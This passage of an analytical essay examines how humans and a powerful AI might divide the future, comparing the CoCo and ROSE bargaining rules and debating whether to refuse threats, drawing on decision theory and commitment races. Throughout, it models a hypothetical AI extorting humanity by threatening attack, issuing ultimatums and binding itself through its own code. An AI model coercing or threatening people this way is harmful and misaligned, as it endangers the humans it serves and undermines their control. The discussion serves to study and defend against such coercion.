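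A person who has made an ordinary promise can later ask whether he still has to keep it. But if machines enforce a coerced deal, the humans living under it might conclude that it was void and be unable to do anything about it. People therefore have to make the moral decision earlier, when they choose whether to build those machines.

Hume offers some support for letting old settlements stand. He says that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation, and that people gradually came to regard their rulers as legitimate. Because generations overlap, he thinks each should mostly keep the constitution it inherits. But he also says that every human institution must change to some extent, and he rejects the idea that a government's original contract still binds distant descendants. A ruler who needs obedience has some reason to win people's acceptance, whereas machines that control the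 resources directly could enforce a 15/85 split without it.

The humans could limit how long the coerced terms last. If the value of the future arrives at a steady rate, they could give the AI 70 per cent of it for slightly more than half the time and 50 per cent afterwards. The AI would get just over 60 units in total, which is enough to make the deal better for it than the profitable attack. The humans would keep about as much as under a permanent 40/60 split, but the unequal terms would eventually end. The AI would have to give up its weapon permanently, or it could demand new concessions when the period ran out.

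The humans could also let the AI use the extorted resources without recognising that it owned them, so that their descendants could still claim them back. EJIL: Talk! describes similar peace settlements, which deal with who controls a territory without recognising the controlling state's sovereignty over it. The humans' descendants would need to be able to change the machines that enforce the deal.

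## Can a rule for dividing take away the gain from threatening?

Humans and AIs could agree beforehand on a rule for dividing the future that gives neither side a larger share for its power to destroy, rather than cancelling coerced deals afterwards. An AI in the costly-attack case would then have no reason to build its weapon. It is hard to find a rule that leaves out weapons but still takes proper account of everything else the two sides can do.

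### The CoCo value

The coco value, usually written CoCo for "cooperative-competitive", rewards weapons generously. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, derive it by splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both sides receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each side receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The two parts add up to the original game. A side's CoCo value is the best result in the first part plus the result of skilful play in the second:

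CoCo value = ½ × (largest joint total) ± ½ × (value of a contest over "my payoff minus yours").

Their example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. They earn the most together, $680, if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. In the contest, both would go to the beach, where the first would earn $300 and the second $100. The rule gives each seller half of the $680, then moves half of the first seller's $200 lead from the second to the first, so the first gets $440 and the second $240. To reach this division, the first seller earns $600 at the beach and pays the second $160 for staying away.

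The contest determines the payment even though it never takes place. In the costly-attack case, the AI's best move in the contest is to attack, which puts it 30 − (−40) = 70 units ahead. It receives half of that lead, 35 units, on top of an equal share of 50, so the AI gets 85 and the humans get 15, as in Nash's game of threats. In the profitable-attack case, the AI would be 100 units ahead, so it gets all 100 units and the humans get none.

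If the AI invents a worse weapon that would leave the humans at −60, its lead in the contest grows to 90 and the split becomes 5/95. Under this rule, a new weapon can never lower its owner's share, because the owner can always leave it out of the contest. This is the main complaint against CoCo in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. Someone who acquires an option he doesn't care about, but which his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent worse weapons, even if no one intends to use them.

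One reader of the series doubted that this was a fault. The reader thought CoCo seems ugly to us because we care about other people, which our payoffs should already reflect, and because our morality is itself a bargain that we don't want to reopen. These reasons may explain why neighbours rarely threaten each other, but they wouldn't restrain an AI that doesn't care about humans and never took part in the bargain.

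Kalai and Kalai discuss a rule, often used by other economists, that ignores the contest and compares only what each side can guarantee itself. They show that it can reward threats even more than CoCo does, though it might seem gentler. In the costly-attack case, the humans can guarantee themselves only −40, because the AI may attack, while the AI can guarantee itself 40 by living apart. Splitting the gains equally from there gives the humans 10 and the AI 90. The AI benefits from both the harm it would do by attacking and the payoff it would get by not attacking. Under CoCo, the AI's share at least reflects what it would lose by carrying out its threat.

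### Which principle has to go?

Kalai and Kalai prove that CoCo is the only rule for two parties with transferable value that satisfies five principles. The division must be efficient. Adding a fixed sum to one side's payoffs must add the same sum to its share. A side that does better than the other in every outcome must get the larger share. Adding an option that only mixes existing ones must not change the division. A side must never lose by gaining an option. Any rule that resists threats must break at least one of these principles, and Diffractor drops the last one.

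If the AI in the running example could, through an accident of nature, do nothing but attack, the humans would sensibly press a button that produced the 15/85 split instead. If the AI could also live in peace, the principle that more options can never hurt it means it must still get at least 85. The humans would then have to give at least as much to an AI that could leave them alone as to one that couldn't help attacking. Diffractor sees no reason why they should.

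The game of chicken also counts against the principle. If one driver's car can only go straight because it has no steering wheel, any sensible driver coming the other way will swerve. Giving the first driver a wheel lets the other demand that he swerve some of the time, so the new option leaves the first driver worse off.

Kalai and Kalai have a good reason for keeping the principle. Two neighbours share a lawn that one of them needs to water. Whoever waters it gets 1 and the other gets 5, and CoCo gives each of them 3 after a payment of 2. If the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks, only the first can water the lawn. A rule that then gave her 1 and him 5 would reward him for the broken sprinkler, so both neighbours would want to break theirs first. The first neighbour could retaliate by telling her gardener to water only if he pays her $4, which would reverse their payoffs. CoCo still gives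 each of them 3 if either sprinkler breaks.

The authors add that it matters who owns the lawn, which a payoff table doesn't show. If the first neighbour owned it and the second merely enjoyed looking at it, charging the second for the view might seem unfair, and 1 and 5 might be the more reasonable result.

### Starting from what each side would really do

An obvious remedy is to follow Buchanan and measure gains relative to what each side would do for its own benefit if there were no agreement. This gives a 50/50 split in the costly-attack case.

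This rule violates continuity, the requirement that tiny changes in payoffs not cause large changes in shares. If an attack is worth 39.9 units to the AI, the AI prefers to live apart, and the humans get 50. If the attack is worth 40.1, the AI prefers to attack. The fallback becomes (−40, 40.1), and the humans get (100 − 40 − 40.1)/2 = 9.95. A change of 0.2 units in the AI's payoff from attacking reduces the humans' share by about 40 units.

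Diffractor defends continuity partly on mathematical grounds and partly by pointing out that small payments can cancel small changes in preferences. The humans could promise the AI 0.2 units for living apart. The AI would then prefer 40.2 to 40.1, the fallback would be (39.8, 40.2), and the humans would get 49.8 of the 100 units. It is a poor rule that lets the humans lose 40 units when a payment of 0.2 would have prevented the loss.

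Agents could also exploit the jump. A commenter on Diffractor's essay objects that if self-interest sets the fallback, agents gain by changing their preferences before the talks. In the example, an AI that could raise the value it places on attacking from 30 to just over 40 would gain about 40 units. The same commenter questions whether a self-interested fallback is any more realistic than CoCo's contest. An agent free to choose any policy can choose to carry out its threat whenever talks fail, and it has reason to do so if that policy leaves it better off.

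Even without these problems, the fallback may not be unique. Diffractor's version allows any arrangement in which neither side would gain by changing its own part, including one coordinated by a shared random signal. Games often have a range of such arrangements, some better for one side and some for the other, so the parties would first have to bargain over which one to use as the fallback.

### The ROSE value

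Diffractor's fuller proposal is the ROSE value, and its central requirement is threat resistance. Suppose each side receives a set of buttons that destroy the other's payoff or its own. Pressing a button has no other effect, and a side can press its buttons alongside any other action. A threat-resistant rule gives the same division with the buttons as without them, even if one side's buttons are far more powerful than the other's. CoCo fails this test because it gives a side half a unit for every unit of the other's payoff that its buttons could destroy.

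The ROSE value keeps several of CoCo's principles, including efficiency, the treatment of fixed sums and indifference to redundant options. Each side also gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone, and small changes in payoffs have only small effects. Neither side gets more than the highest payoff it could reach without being paid.

The rule is simplest when only one side can act and the other can only pay. The acting side then receives exactly the best payoff it could have obtained for itself, and the paying side keeps the rest. Suppose the humans will go along with whatever the AI does and can only offer it payments. In the costly-attack case, the AI's best payoff is the 50 from the joint plan, so the split is 50/50. In the profitable-attack case, it is 60, so the humans pay the AI 10 units to choose the joint plan, and they keep 40.

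Diffractor proves that no other division is possible in this simple case. The proof relies on threat resistance, efficiency, indifference to redundant options, each side's guarantee, and the principle that the acting side never loses by gaining options. The proof for the profitable-attack case runs as follows.

In an imaginary game, the AI can choose only between the joint plan at (50, 50) and a button that produces (40, 60). The AI can guarantee itself 60 by pressing the button, and the humans get at least 40 whatever it does. Since there are only 100 units, the division must be 40 for the humans and 60 for the AI.

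Next, give the AI free buttons that destroy its own payoff or the humans'. By threat resistance, the division stays at 40/60.

The next step is to add the two missing options, living apart and attacking. Living apart gives (40, 40), which the AI could already produce by pressing the special button and destroying 20 of its own units. Attacking gives (−40, 60), which it could already produce by pressing the button and destroying 80 of the humans' units. Both options are redundant, so adding them still doesn't change the division.

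Finally, removing the special button and the means of destruction restores the original game. The AI has lost options, so it can't get more than 60. But it can still guarantee itself 60 by attacking, so it gets exactly 60. Efficiency gives the humans the remaining 40.

The argument is short and I would not know which step to attack, except at its premises.

The most doubtful premise is that the acting side never loses by gaining options, since Diffractor rejects that principle for games in general. The premise is more plausible here because the other side has no actions of its own and can respond only by paying.

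### When both sides can act

ROSE stands for random-order surplus extraction, which describes how the rule works when both sides have choices. A hypothetical coin toss decides who goes first. The first side commits itself to an action and pays the other just enough to respond with whatever makes the total largest. Before they carry this out, the second side can propose the best joint plan instead, promise the first side what it would have kept, and take the rest. Each side's ROSE value is its average over the two orders.

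Let *T* be the largest joint total, and let *K* be the most a side could keep by going first. For any action, that is the largest total the other side could then bring about, minus the most the other side could then get for itself. The two shares are

AI's share = T/2 + (K of the AI − K of the humans)/2

humans' share = T/2 + (K of the humans − K of the AI)/2.

The table shows what each first move would be worth in the running example. If either side stays out of the joint plan and nobody attacks, the two sides live apart.

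| Case | First move | Largest total | Other side's best payoff | First side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attack | Humans join | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Costly attack | Humans stay apart | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Costly attack | AI joins | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Costly attack | AI stays apart | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Costly attack | AI attacks | −10 | −40 | 30 |
| Profitable attack | Humans join | 100 | 60 | 40 |
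| Profitable attack | Humans stay apart | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Profitable attack | AI joins | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Profitable attack | AI stays apart | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Profitable attack | AI attacks | 20 | −40 | 60 |

In the costly-attack case, each side could keep 50 by going first, so the AI's share is 50 + (50 − 50)/2 = 50. In the profitable-attack case, the AI could keep 60 and the humans 40, so the AI's share is 50 + (60 − 40)/2 = 60 and the humans' is 40. Choosing between actions at random would not help either side here.

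The harm to the humans does not affect the AI's share. If the attack left the humans at −400 instead of −40, the largest total after an attack and the humans' best payoff would both fall by 360, so the AI would keep the same amount. Only the attack's benefit to the AI can raise its share.

The rule also avoids the sudden jump that occurs with the self-interested fallback. The AI gets 50 if an attack is worth anything up to 50 to it, and above that its share rises one for one with the attack's value. An attack worth 39 and one worth 41 lead to the same equal split, though only one of them counts as a threat under the strategic test.

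Some incentive to prepare for war remains. An AI that could raise the value of an attack from 30 to 60 would increase its share by 10 units under ROSE and 15 under CoCo, so it would build the factories if they cost less than that gain. If it could rewrite its goals for nothing, the rule would reward it for doing so, because the calculation uses only its present payoffs.

The rule also depends on who holds the proceeds of the joint plan before any transfers. The example assumes that they arrive as (50, 50). If the same plan produced (60, 40), ROSE would divide the total 60/40 in the costly-attack case, while CoCo would still give 15/85. An AI that couldn't profit from threats might therefore compete to have the output delivered to its own warehouses. Its gain would be limited, because the humans would get 40 even if all 100 units arrived there.

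Giving up the principle about extra options has the drawback that Kalai and Kalai predicted. When both neighbours can water the lawn, ROSE gives each of them 3. If the second neighbour breaks his own sprinkler, he gets 5, a gain of 2, and the first gets only 1, her best payoff from acting alone.

### The baker and the asteroid

A reader objected to ROSE with the example of Bob, a baker who has already made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Since Bob gains nothing by throwing it away, ROSE requires Alice to pay him only about a cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way. If the bread is worth $5 to Alice, she would pay $2.50 under CoCo.

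The reader also suggested that Bob could partly solve the problem by phoning Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he does better by not baking unless she promises to cover them, so she would commit to paying $1.01. If there were only an even chance that she would want the bread, she could agree to pay $2.02 when she did. This covers Bob's costs and could cover his time, but it still leaves him with almost none of the gain from the trade. A second customer would help him more. If that customer would pay $3, Bob could get $3 without Alice, so Alice would have to match it.

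The same feature of the rule looks much better in the asteroid case. Without the joint plan, each side has 40 units before the asteroid appears. Under ROSE, the humans pay the AI only the one unit that deflecting the asteroid costs, whereas under CoCo they pay 40.5 and end up slightly below zero. Many people would call the first price fair and the second exploitation, but Bob and the AI are in the same position, since each can provide something worth far more to the other party than it costs to supply.

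People who want Bob to earn a profit and the AI to charge only its costs must appeal to something outside the payoffs, such as a duty to rescue. They could also say that bakers need profits to stay in business, whereas nobody needs to encourage AIs to wait for asteroids.

### Threats with conditions attached

Diffractor calls the rule threat-resistant instead of threat-proof because the buttons in the requirement destroy value whatever the victim does, while real extortionists usually destroy value only if the victim refuses.

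Suppose the humans can also choose a version of the joint plan that produces (15, 85), and the AI can bind itself to attack unless they choose it. The humans' best response is to accept 15, so the AI would get 85 by going first. The humans would still get 50 by going first. The AI's ROSE share therefore rises to 50 + (85 − 50)/2 = 67.5 units, and the humans' share falls to 32.5. If the AI could demand all 100 units, the humans' share would be 25 and the AI's would be 75.

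This is a serious weakness, because the ultimatum is much closer to the original story of the costly attack than an unconditional attack is. The 50/50 result holds only if the AI cannot issue such ultimatums.

ROSE still limits the damage in two ways. The humans benefit when they go first, and the AI's gain depends on what it demands rather than on how terrible the attack would be, so once the humans would give up everything to avoid the attack, a worse weapon doesn't increase that gain.

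Another reader of the series thought a rule should not resist every demand of this kind. If somebody finds an action that makes him ten dollars better off, the reader argued, others can reasonably pay him ten dollars not to take it. That is a fair defence of 40/60 as a prediction in the profitable-attack case, but by the same reasoning, a burglar would be entitled to the value of whatever he could steal.

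Another reader pointed out that a conditional threat is hard to tell from a conditional reward. In Bob's trade, if he can bind himself to hand over the bread only for $5, he keeps $5 by going first and nothing by going second, and ROSE gives him $2.50. The same kind of action that lets the baker earn a profit lets the AI extort. To allow one and forbid the other, the rule would need a baseline for judging whether Alice was losing something she already had.

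### What remains unproved

Diffractor at first had no proof that ROSE is the only suitable rule when two parties can both act. A later note reports a proof modelled on the one for the simple case, but says that its premises are not obvious enough to be satisfying. So someone might accept every natural requirement and still prefer a different rule.

The rule can also give more than one answer when value isn't transferable. Diffractor suggested that the parties bargain again over which answer to use, and repeat this until very little remains in dispute. A reader objected that one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything over the little that remained. Diffractor replied that you can't prevent others from behaving badly, but you can act so that they don't gain by it.

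All the answers are at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, provided the loser can still walk away. Negotiators could use this as a rough check without calculating anything else.

Diffractor's first extension to larger groups treated each possible alliance as a single player, and it failed in an example about a shared house with a bomb in it. The bomb counts as a player that loses $1 if it doesn't explode, so paying it a dollar is enough to stop it exploding. But every alliance preferred to let its rivals pay. The rule therefore gave the bomb less than it could get by exploding, so it would have exploded. The final version averages over every order in which the players could move, and Diffractor proves that it gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone.

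In later comments, Diffractor described a new candidate meant to deal with conditional threats, then found that it failed too. Diffractor says a further candidate provably avoids the problem but still needs much work.

### Why would the stronger side agree?

ROSE gives each party at least what it could secure alone, so each has some reason to accept the rule. In the costly-attack case, the AI can secure 40 and gets 50. In the profitable-attack case, it can secure 60 and gets exactly 60, so the humans would have to add a little more to give it a positive reason to agree.

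A strong AI would get 85 or 100 units under CoCo, more than its ROSE share, but it might still prefer ROSE if it expected to meet stronger opponents later. If it were equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker party in its next encounter, its expected share under CoCo would be the average of 85 and 15, which is 50, the same as under ROSE. If it also had to use 5 units on weapons each time, CoCo would leave it with 45. The risk of a threat misfiring would make CoCo even less attractive.

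None of this would persuade an AI that was certain to remain the strongest. One reader asked how parties without any sense of fairness could reach a deal if they favoured different rules, and the series doesn't settle the question. The parties would have to bargain over which rule to use, and an AI that can threaten the humans over the division can also threaten them over that choice.

Kalai and Kalai face the same problem in reverse. To show that both sides would voluntarily accept CoCo, they assume that each plays its part in the contest if the other declines. In the costly-attack case, the AI would therefore attack humans who refuse arbitration, even though it loses 10 units by attacking. If the humans expect the attack and would give in, the AI loses 35 units by agreeing to ROSE. If they would not give in and the AI would then leave them alone, it gains 10 units by agreeing.

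## Is it rational to refuse every threat on principle?

Whether a strong AI would settle for a fair division depends largely on how it expects the humans to respond to a threat, so the humans have a reason to decide on their response before it makes one. Some writers on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, think the humans should resolve to refuse every threat, even when being attacked would be much worse than giving in.

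### The argument from policy

In the costly-attack case, suppose the AI can commit itself to attacking if the humans reject its demand for 85 units. If it expects them to give in, it makes the threat, because 85 units is more than the 50 it would get from a fair deal. If it expects them to refuse, it takes the fair deal, because threatening would bring it only the 30 units from an attack. Humans who always refuse get 50 units, and humans who habitually give in get 15.

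If the AI does make a threat, refusing it leaves the humans with −40 instead of 15, a loss of 55 units. But the AI will rarely make the threat if it expects them to refuse and accept that loss.

This works only if the AI can see what the humans' policy is. It can learn little from an announcement, because humans who planned to give in would also claim that they would refuse. The AI would have to study their laws, their past conduct or the way their leaders reason. It doesn't need to be certain that they will refuse. If it thinks they will refuse with probability *p*, threatening is worth 85 − 55*p* to it, which is less than 50 once *p* exceeds 7/11, or about 64 per cent. A society that changes its government every few years might not be predictable enough to meet even that standard.

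The AI must also adjust its behaviour to what it sees. Some AIs might make threats whatever humans do, perhaps because they committed to this before they knew anything about humans. If a fraction *f* of AIs behave like this, humans who refuse get 50 − 90*f* units on average, while humans who give in get 15 from every AI. Refusing is better on average only if *f* is below 7/18, or about 39 per cent.

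Finally, the AI must do worse by carrying out its threat than by never making it, which rules out the case where attacking is profitable. The strategic test gives slightly different results. If an attack were worth 45 units to the AI, it would rather attack than live apart, so its demand would not be a threat by that test. But it would still prefer 50 units to 45, and humans who held out for an equal split could expect to get it.

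### Why reputation is not enough

A more familiar reason for refusing threats is that giving in to one invites others. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) credits the formal version of this idea to David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who proposed solutions to the chain-store paradox in 1982.

In the puzzle, a company has shops in twenty towns and faces a possible competitor in each. A price war would cost it money in one town but might frighten off competitors in the others. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so a rational owner wouldn't fight there. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the nineteenth town would frighten nobody either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. The puzzle is resolved if competitors slightly suspect that the owner always fights. Early price wars can then be worth their cost because they strengthen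 the suspicion.

Humans who refuse a committed AI lose 55 units. Each later threat that their refusal prevents saves them 35, so refusing is worthwhile if it prevents at least two. But if a single dispute settles the whole long-term future, there are no later threats to prevent, and the humans have no reputational reason to refuse.

The policy argument can still apply to a single dispute, because the AI may predict that the humans will refuse and decide not to threaten them. A shopkeeper whose windows are smashed after he refuses a gang has at least shown other gangs that he will refuse. But if the AI wrongly predicts that the humans will give in, and attacks when they refuse, they lose 55 units and gain nothing in return, because there is nobody else to deter.

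Even a target that cares about its reputation may give in if the threatener makes up for the reputation it would lose. *Goliath's Curse* (2010), an article on coercion between states, argues that a challenger can do this by demanding less or offering something in return. Suppose refusing the AI would save the humans 60 units in later disputes. Refusal would then be worth −40 + 60 = 20 units to them, so they would reject a demand that left them 15 but accept one that left them 21. An AI that estimated the later savings at only 50 units would wrongly expect them to accept 15, and would then have to attack. The article argues that military strength makes such mistakes more likely, and illustrates this with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland.

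### When the threat has already been made

Suppose the AI misjudges the humans, commits itself to the attack and sends its demand. Philosophers disagree about what a rational person would do next.

According to causal decision theory, people should choose the action with the best effects. Paying would leave the humans with 15 units and refusing would leave them with −40. Neither action can undo the threat, so they should pay.

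Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory as an alternative. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain that its followers ask which output of their decision function would have the best results, rather than which physical action would. When two identical calculators add 7 and 5, neither causes the other to show 12, but both answers depend on the same sum. Similarly, the humans' choice and the AI's earlier prediction of it may both depend on how the humans reason.

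Suppose the AI predicts the humans correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether they would refuse or give in. If their reasoning leads them to refuse, they receive a threat only 5 per cent of the time, and their average is 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 40 = 45.5 units. If their reasoning leads them to give in, their average is 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 50 = 16.75 units. Under functional decision theory, they should therefore refuse, even when a threat has arrived and they can see that the AI predicted wrongly. Refusing has the higher average as long as the AI is right more than 72 per cent of the time.

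The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the advice to refuse every threat insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Blackmailers may usually leave refusers alone, but this victim can no longer choose to be left alone. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove this from premises both sides would accept.

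Defenders of the theory reply that refusers do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. Refusers may do better once we count people who never receive a letter because blackmailers know they would refuse. Schwarz prefers to compare how well people choose across a wide range of situations, however they got into them. A commenter on his essay objects that this gives too much weight to situations that refusers seldom face.

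Schwarz also points out that followers of functional decision theory would do badly if somebody set out to punish them. A commenter replies, convincingly, that somebody could equally punish the followers of any other theory.

Another defence of refusal, which a reader passed on to Schwarz, is that the person reading the blackmail letter may be a detailed simulation that the blackmailer is running to predict how the real victim would respond. If the simulated victim refuses, the blackmailer doesn't send the real letter. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. That seems reasonable when the blackmailer is human, but people would have less reason to be sure if an AI could simulate them in detail. If they also cared what happened to their real counterparts, even causal decision theory could favour refusal, because a simulated refusal would cause the AI to drop the threat.

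### Judging the act and the disposition

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) attacks the theory with a case in which following it is fatal. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the chooser to take the right one. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The chooser is alone in the universe, so her choice can't influence anyone else.

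Under functional decision theory, she should take the left box, because people who reason that way almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. Humans who face an AI committed to its threat are in much the same position, since they know they will get 15 if they give in and −40 if they refuse.

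Abram Demski, a researcher who works on related theories, replied that a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it. We can then compare policies by the chances people had before anyone saw a bomb. By that measure, taking the left box is an excellent policy with one extraordinarily unlikely bad result. MacAskill had objected that relying on earlier beliefs would make people ignore what they learn, such as the discovery that they prefer hummus to avocado. Demski answered that a policy can include different choices for different discoveries, so the best policy in advance is to eat whichever turns out to taste better.

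MacAskill proposes judging acts and dispositions separately, each by its effects. Becoming the sort of person who refuses blackmail can be rational even though the act of refusing is not. Someone who really has this disposition will refuse, with no secret plan to give in, and MacAskill would call the refusal an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition.

Schwarz would rather change what people want. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer by ordinary causal reasoning. If the humans felt submission to the AI as a loss of more than 55 units, they would refuse too, and an AI that knew this would have no reason to threaten them.

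These disagreements matter less if the humans still have time to prepare. DiGiovanni (2023) notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that followers of causal decision theory can also commit in advance to a policy that will benefit them. Humans who haven't yet been threatened could therefore agree to commit to refusing threats, even if they disagree about which theory of rational choice is correct.

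How the AI makes its prediction may also matter. MacAskill observes that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, without reproducing anyone's reasoning. Similarly, an AI might expect humans to give in only because earlier governments often paid ransoms. On MacAskill's reading, functional decision theory treats the link between such a prediction and the humans' choice as a mere correlation, so it would give them no special reason to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for identifying what depends on a decision in the sense their theory requires.

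### What if the threatener has a policy too?

The argument for refusal assumes that the AI adapts to the humans' policy while the humans ignore the AI's. But the AI could adopt its own rule of demanding 85 units and attacking anyone who refuses, no matter how firmly they have committed to refusing. If the humans knew it would never reconsider, they would do better to give in to its demand.

The table shows what each combination of policies gives the humans and the AI.

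| | The AI demands 85 and attacks if refused | The AI proposes an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| The humans refuse threats | (−40, 30) | (50, 50) |
| The humans give in to threats | (15, 85) | (50, 50) |

There are two equilibria. If the AI is sure the humans will refuse, it does best to propose an equal split, and the humans have no reason to change their policy. If the humans are sure the AI will demand 85, they do best to give in, and the AI has no reason to change its policy either. The humans prefer the equal split and the AI prefers the 15/85 split, but the table doesn't show which they will reach.

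The table also shows that a policy of refusal helps the humans only if it makes the AI less likely to issue the demand. Once the AI's choice is fixed, refusing never gives the humans more than giving in would, and it can give them 55 units less. If the AI ignores the humans' policy, the policy can't deter it, which is why the AI may prefer to ignore it.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and not about how a situation arose. Unless they worry enough about their reputation or retaliation, such agents threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to anyone whose threats they believe. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

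Each side's choices depend on what it has learned about the other so far, so a side can lose the race to commit first by thinking about its opponent for too long, even if it acts no later than the opponent does. Both sides would benefit from learning more before committing themselves, but each has a reason to stop learning early.

Parties that refuse every threat may commit to conflicting rules. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and go to war. The two solutions agree when value is fully transferable, but the running example can still produce a similar clash. Suppose the AI contributes more to the joint plan and commits to accepting no less than 70 units, while the humans commit to no less than 50. Their demands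 total 120 units, but there are only 100 to divide, and each side thinks it is resisting extortion.

People mostly avoid such disasters, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs might not, because an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and its victims might find it harder to retaliate. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but, luckily for everyone, couldn't commit herself to doing it.

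### Acting as if one had not yet looked

Some people think advanced AIs will avoid commitment races by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned certain facts, even after it has learned them. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays after heads, even though by then it will get nothing in return.

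This way of reasoning would let the humans refuse a threat, or an AI carry one out, without having committed themselves beforehand. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents will each avoid letting their demands depend on the other's. They are then like two drivers in a game of chicken who must choose at the same moment. The more confident a driver is that the other will swerve, the more reason they have to drive straight, and both drivers may be too confident.

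DiGiovanni questions the common suggestion to commit to a fair demand and leave the other side to respond as best it can. Someone who follows this advice refuses to adapt for fear of exploitation, and the other side may refuse for the same reason. The suggestion would work if nearly all capable agents reasoned alike and settled on the same fair demand. But two agents could accept the same decision theory and still reason differently because they had met different opponents or noticed different evidence. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

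Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, adds that an updateless agent can get stuck with its early mistakes. An AI that decided after a few seconds' thought that humans always back down might go on acting on that belief after meeting humans who don't. Soto suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complicated surroundings, partly because they would more often fail to coordinate. Soto also doubts that superintelligent AIs will solve this problem just because they can solve others too hard for us, since an AI's rivals may become harder to predict as it gets better at predicting them.

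*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that each side could escape the other's influence by not simulating it until both had made their commitments. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

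### What might favour one side

If the two policies were perfectly symmetrical, there would be no reason to expect refusal to prevail over threats. They differ in some ways, but not all of the differences favour the humans.

Each potential victim who refuses makes threatening less profitable, so potential victims have a common interest in persuading everyone to refuse. Threateners have less reason to cooperate, since two AIs that each demand 85 of the same 100 units can't both collect. As DiGiovanni notes, a fair demand is also acceptable to more partners than an extortionate one, so an agent that expects to meet many others takes less risk by being fair.

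However, the AI has less to lose from an attack, which would leave it 20 units worse off than an equal split and the humans 90 units worse off. It can also seek out and threaten people who are likely to give in. A human policy of refusal has to survive elections, panic and honest disagreement about whether it is wise, whereas an AI might write its policy into its code.

Victims' shared interest may do little for humanity if there is only one AI and no other victims, but the AI would still have its advantages.

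### Boulders

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him should swerve, even if he has sworn never to give in to threats. The boulder will keep rolling whatever his policy is, so refusing to swerve would deter nothing. He should also get out of the way of a charging animal that cannot predict what he will do.

Anyone who refuses threats faces a puzzle about opponents that cannot change their demands. Suppose two players can divide $10 only if both accept the same split, and one of them is a rock with "$9" painted on it. A person who thinks $1 is better than nothing will let the rock have $9. If people give way to mindless things, an intelligent agent can benefit by acting like one. It could stop responding to arguments or send a representative who has no authority to change the terms. Some companies do this to customers by employing staff who can only read out a refusal.

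The usual answer is to refuse only threats made to influence the person threatened. On this view, a driver should swerve for a boulder that fell by itself, but not for one that somebody pushed to make drivers swerve. This follows from judging a policy by how others respond to it. Nobody pushes boulders at drivers who are known to ignore them, but refusing to swerve doesn't make natural rockfalls any less common.

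Suppose the humans discover an automatic weapon that will reduce them to −40 units unless they hand over 35 of their 50, and they can't tell whether it was left over from an accident or built by an AI to extort them. If they refuse in every such case, they do better on average than if they always gave in only if fewer than 39 per cent of these weapons would have existed whatever their policy was. The calculation is the same as for AIs that threaten regardless.

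They also can't safely give in whenever a weapon looks like an accident. An AI that knew of this rule would make its weapon look accidental, so the rule would encourage more of the weapons it was meant to exclude. They would need evidence that the AI couldn't fake, such as records of where the weapon came from. Without it, they have to choose between sometimes refusing when the weapon really is an accident and sometimes giving in to an extortionist. They might also try giving in only some of the time.

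### Saving strength for another fight

Refusing every threat can also be a mistake when resisting uses up resources. Treisman shows that the usual case against appeasement fails if a state faces several challengers and lacks the resources to fight them all. Conceding to one may preserve the strength it needs to deter the others.

Suppose the humans hold two regions worth 40 units each, and their forces can fight only one war. A minor AI demands 5 units from the first region, while a stronger AI will seize the second as soon as those forces are gone. If the humans fight over the 5 units and win, they keep the first region but lose the second, which leaves them with 40 units. If they give up the 5 units instead, they keep 75.

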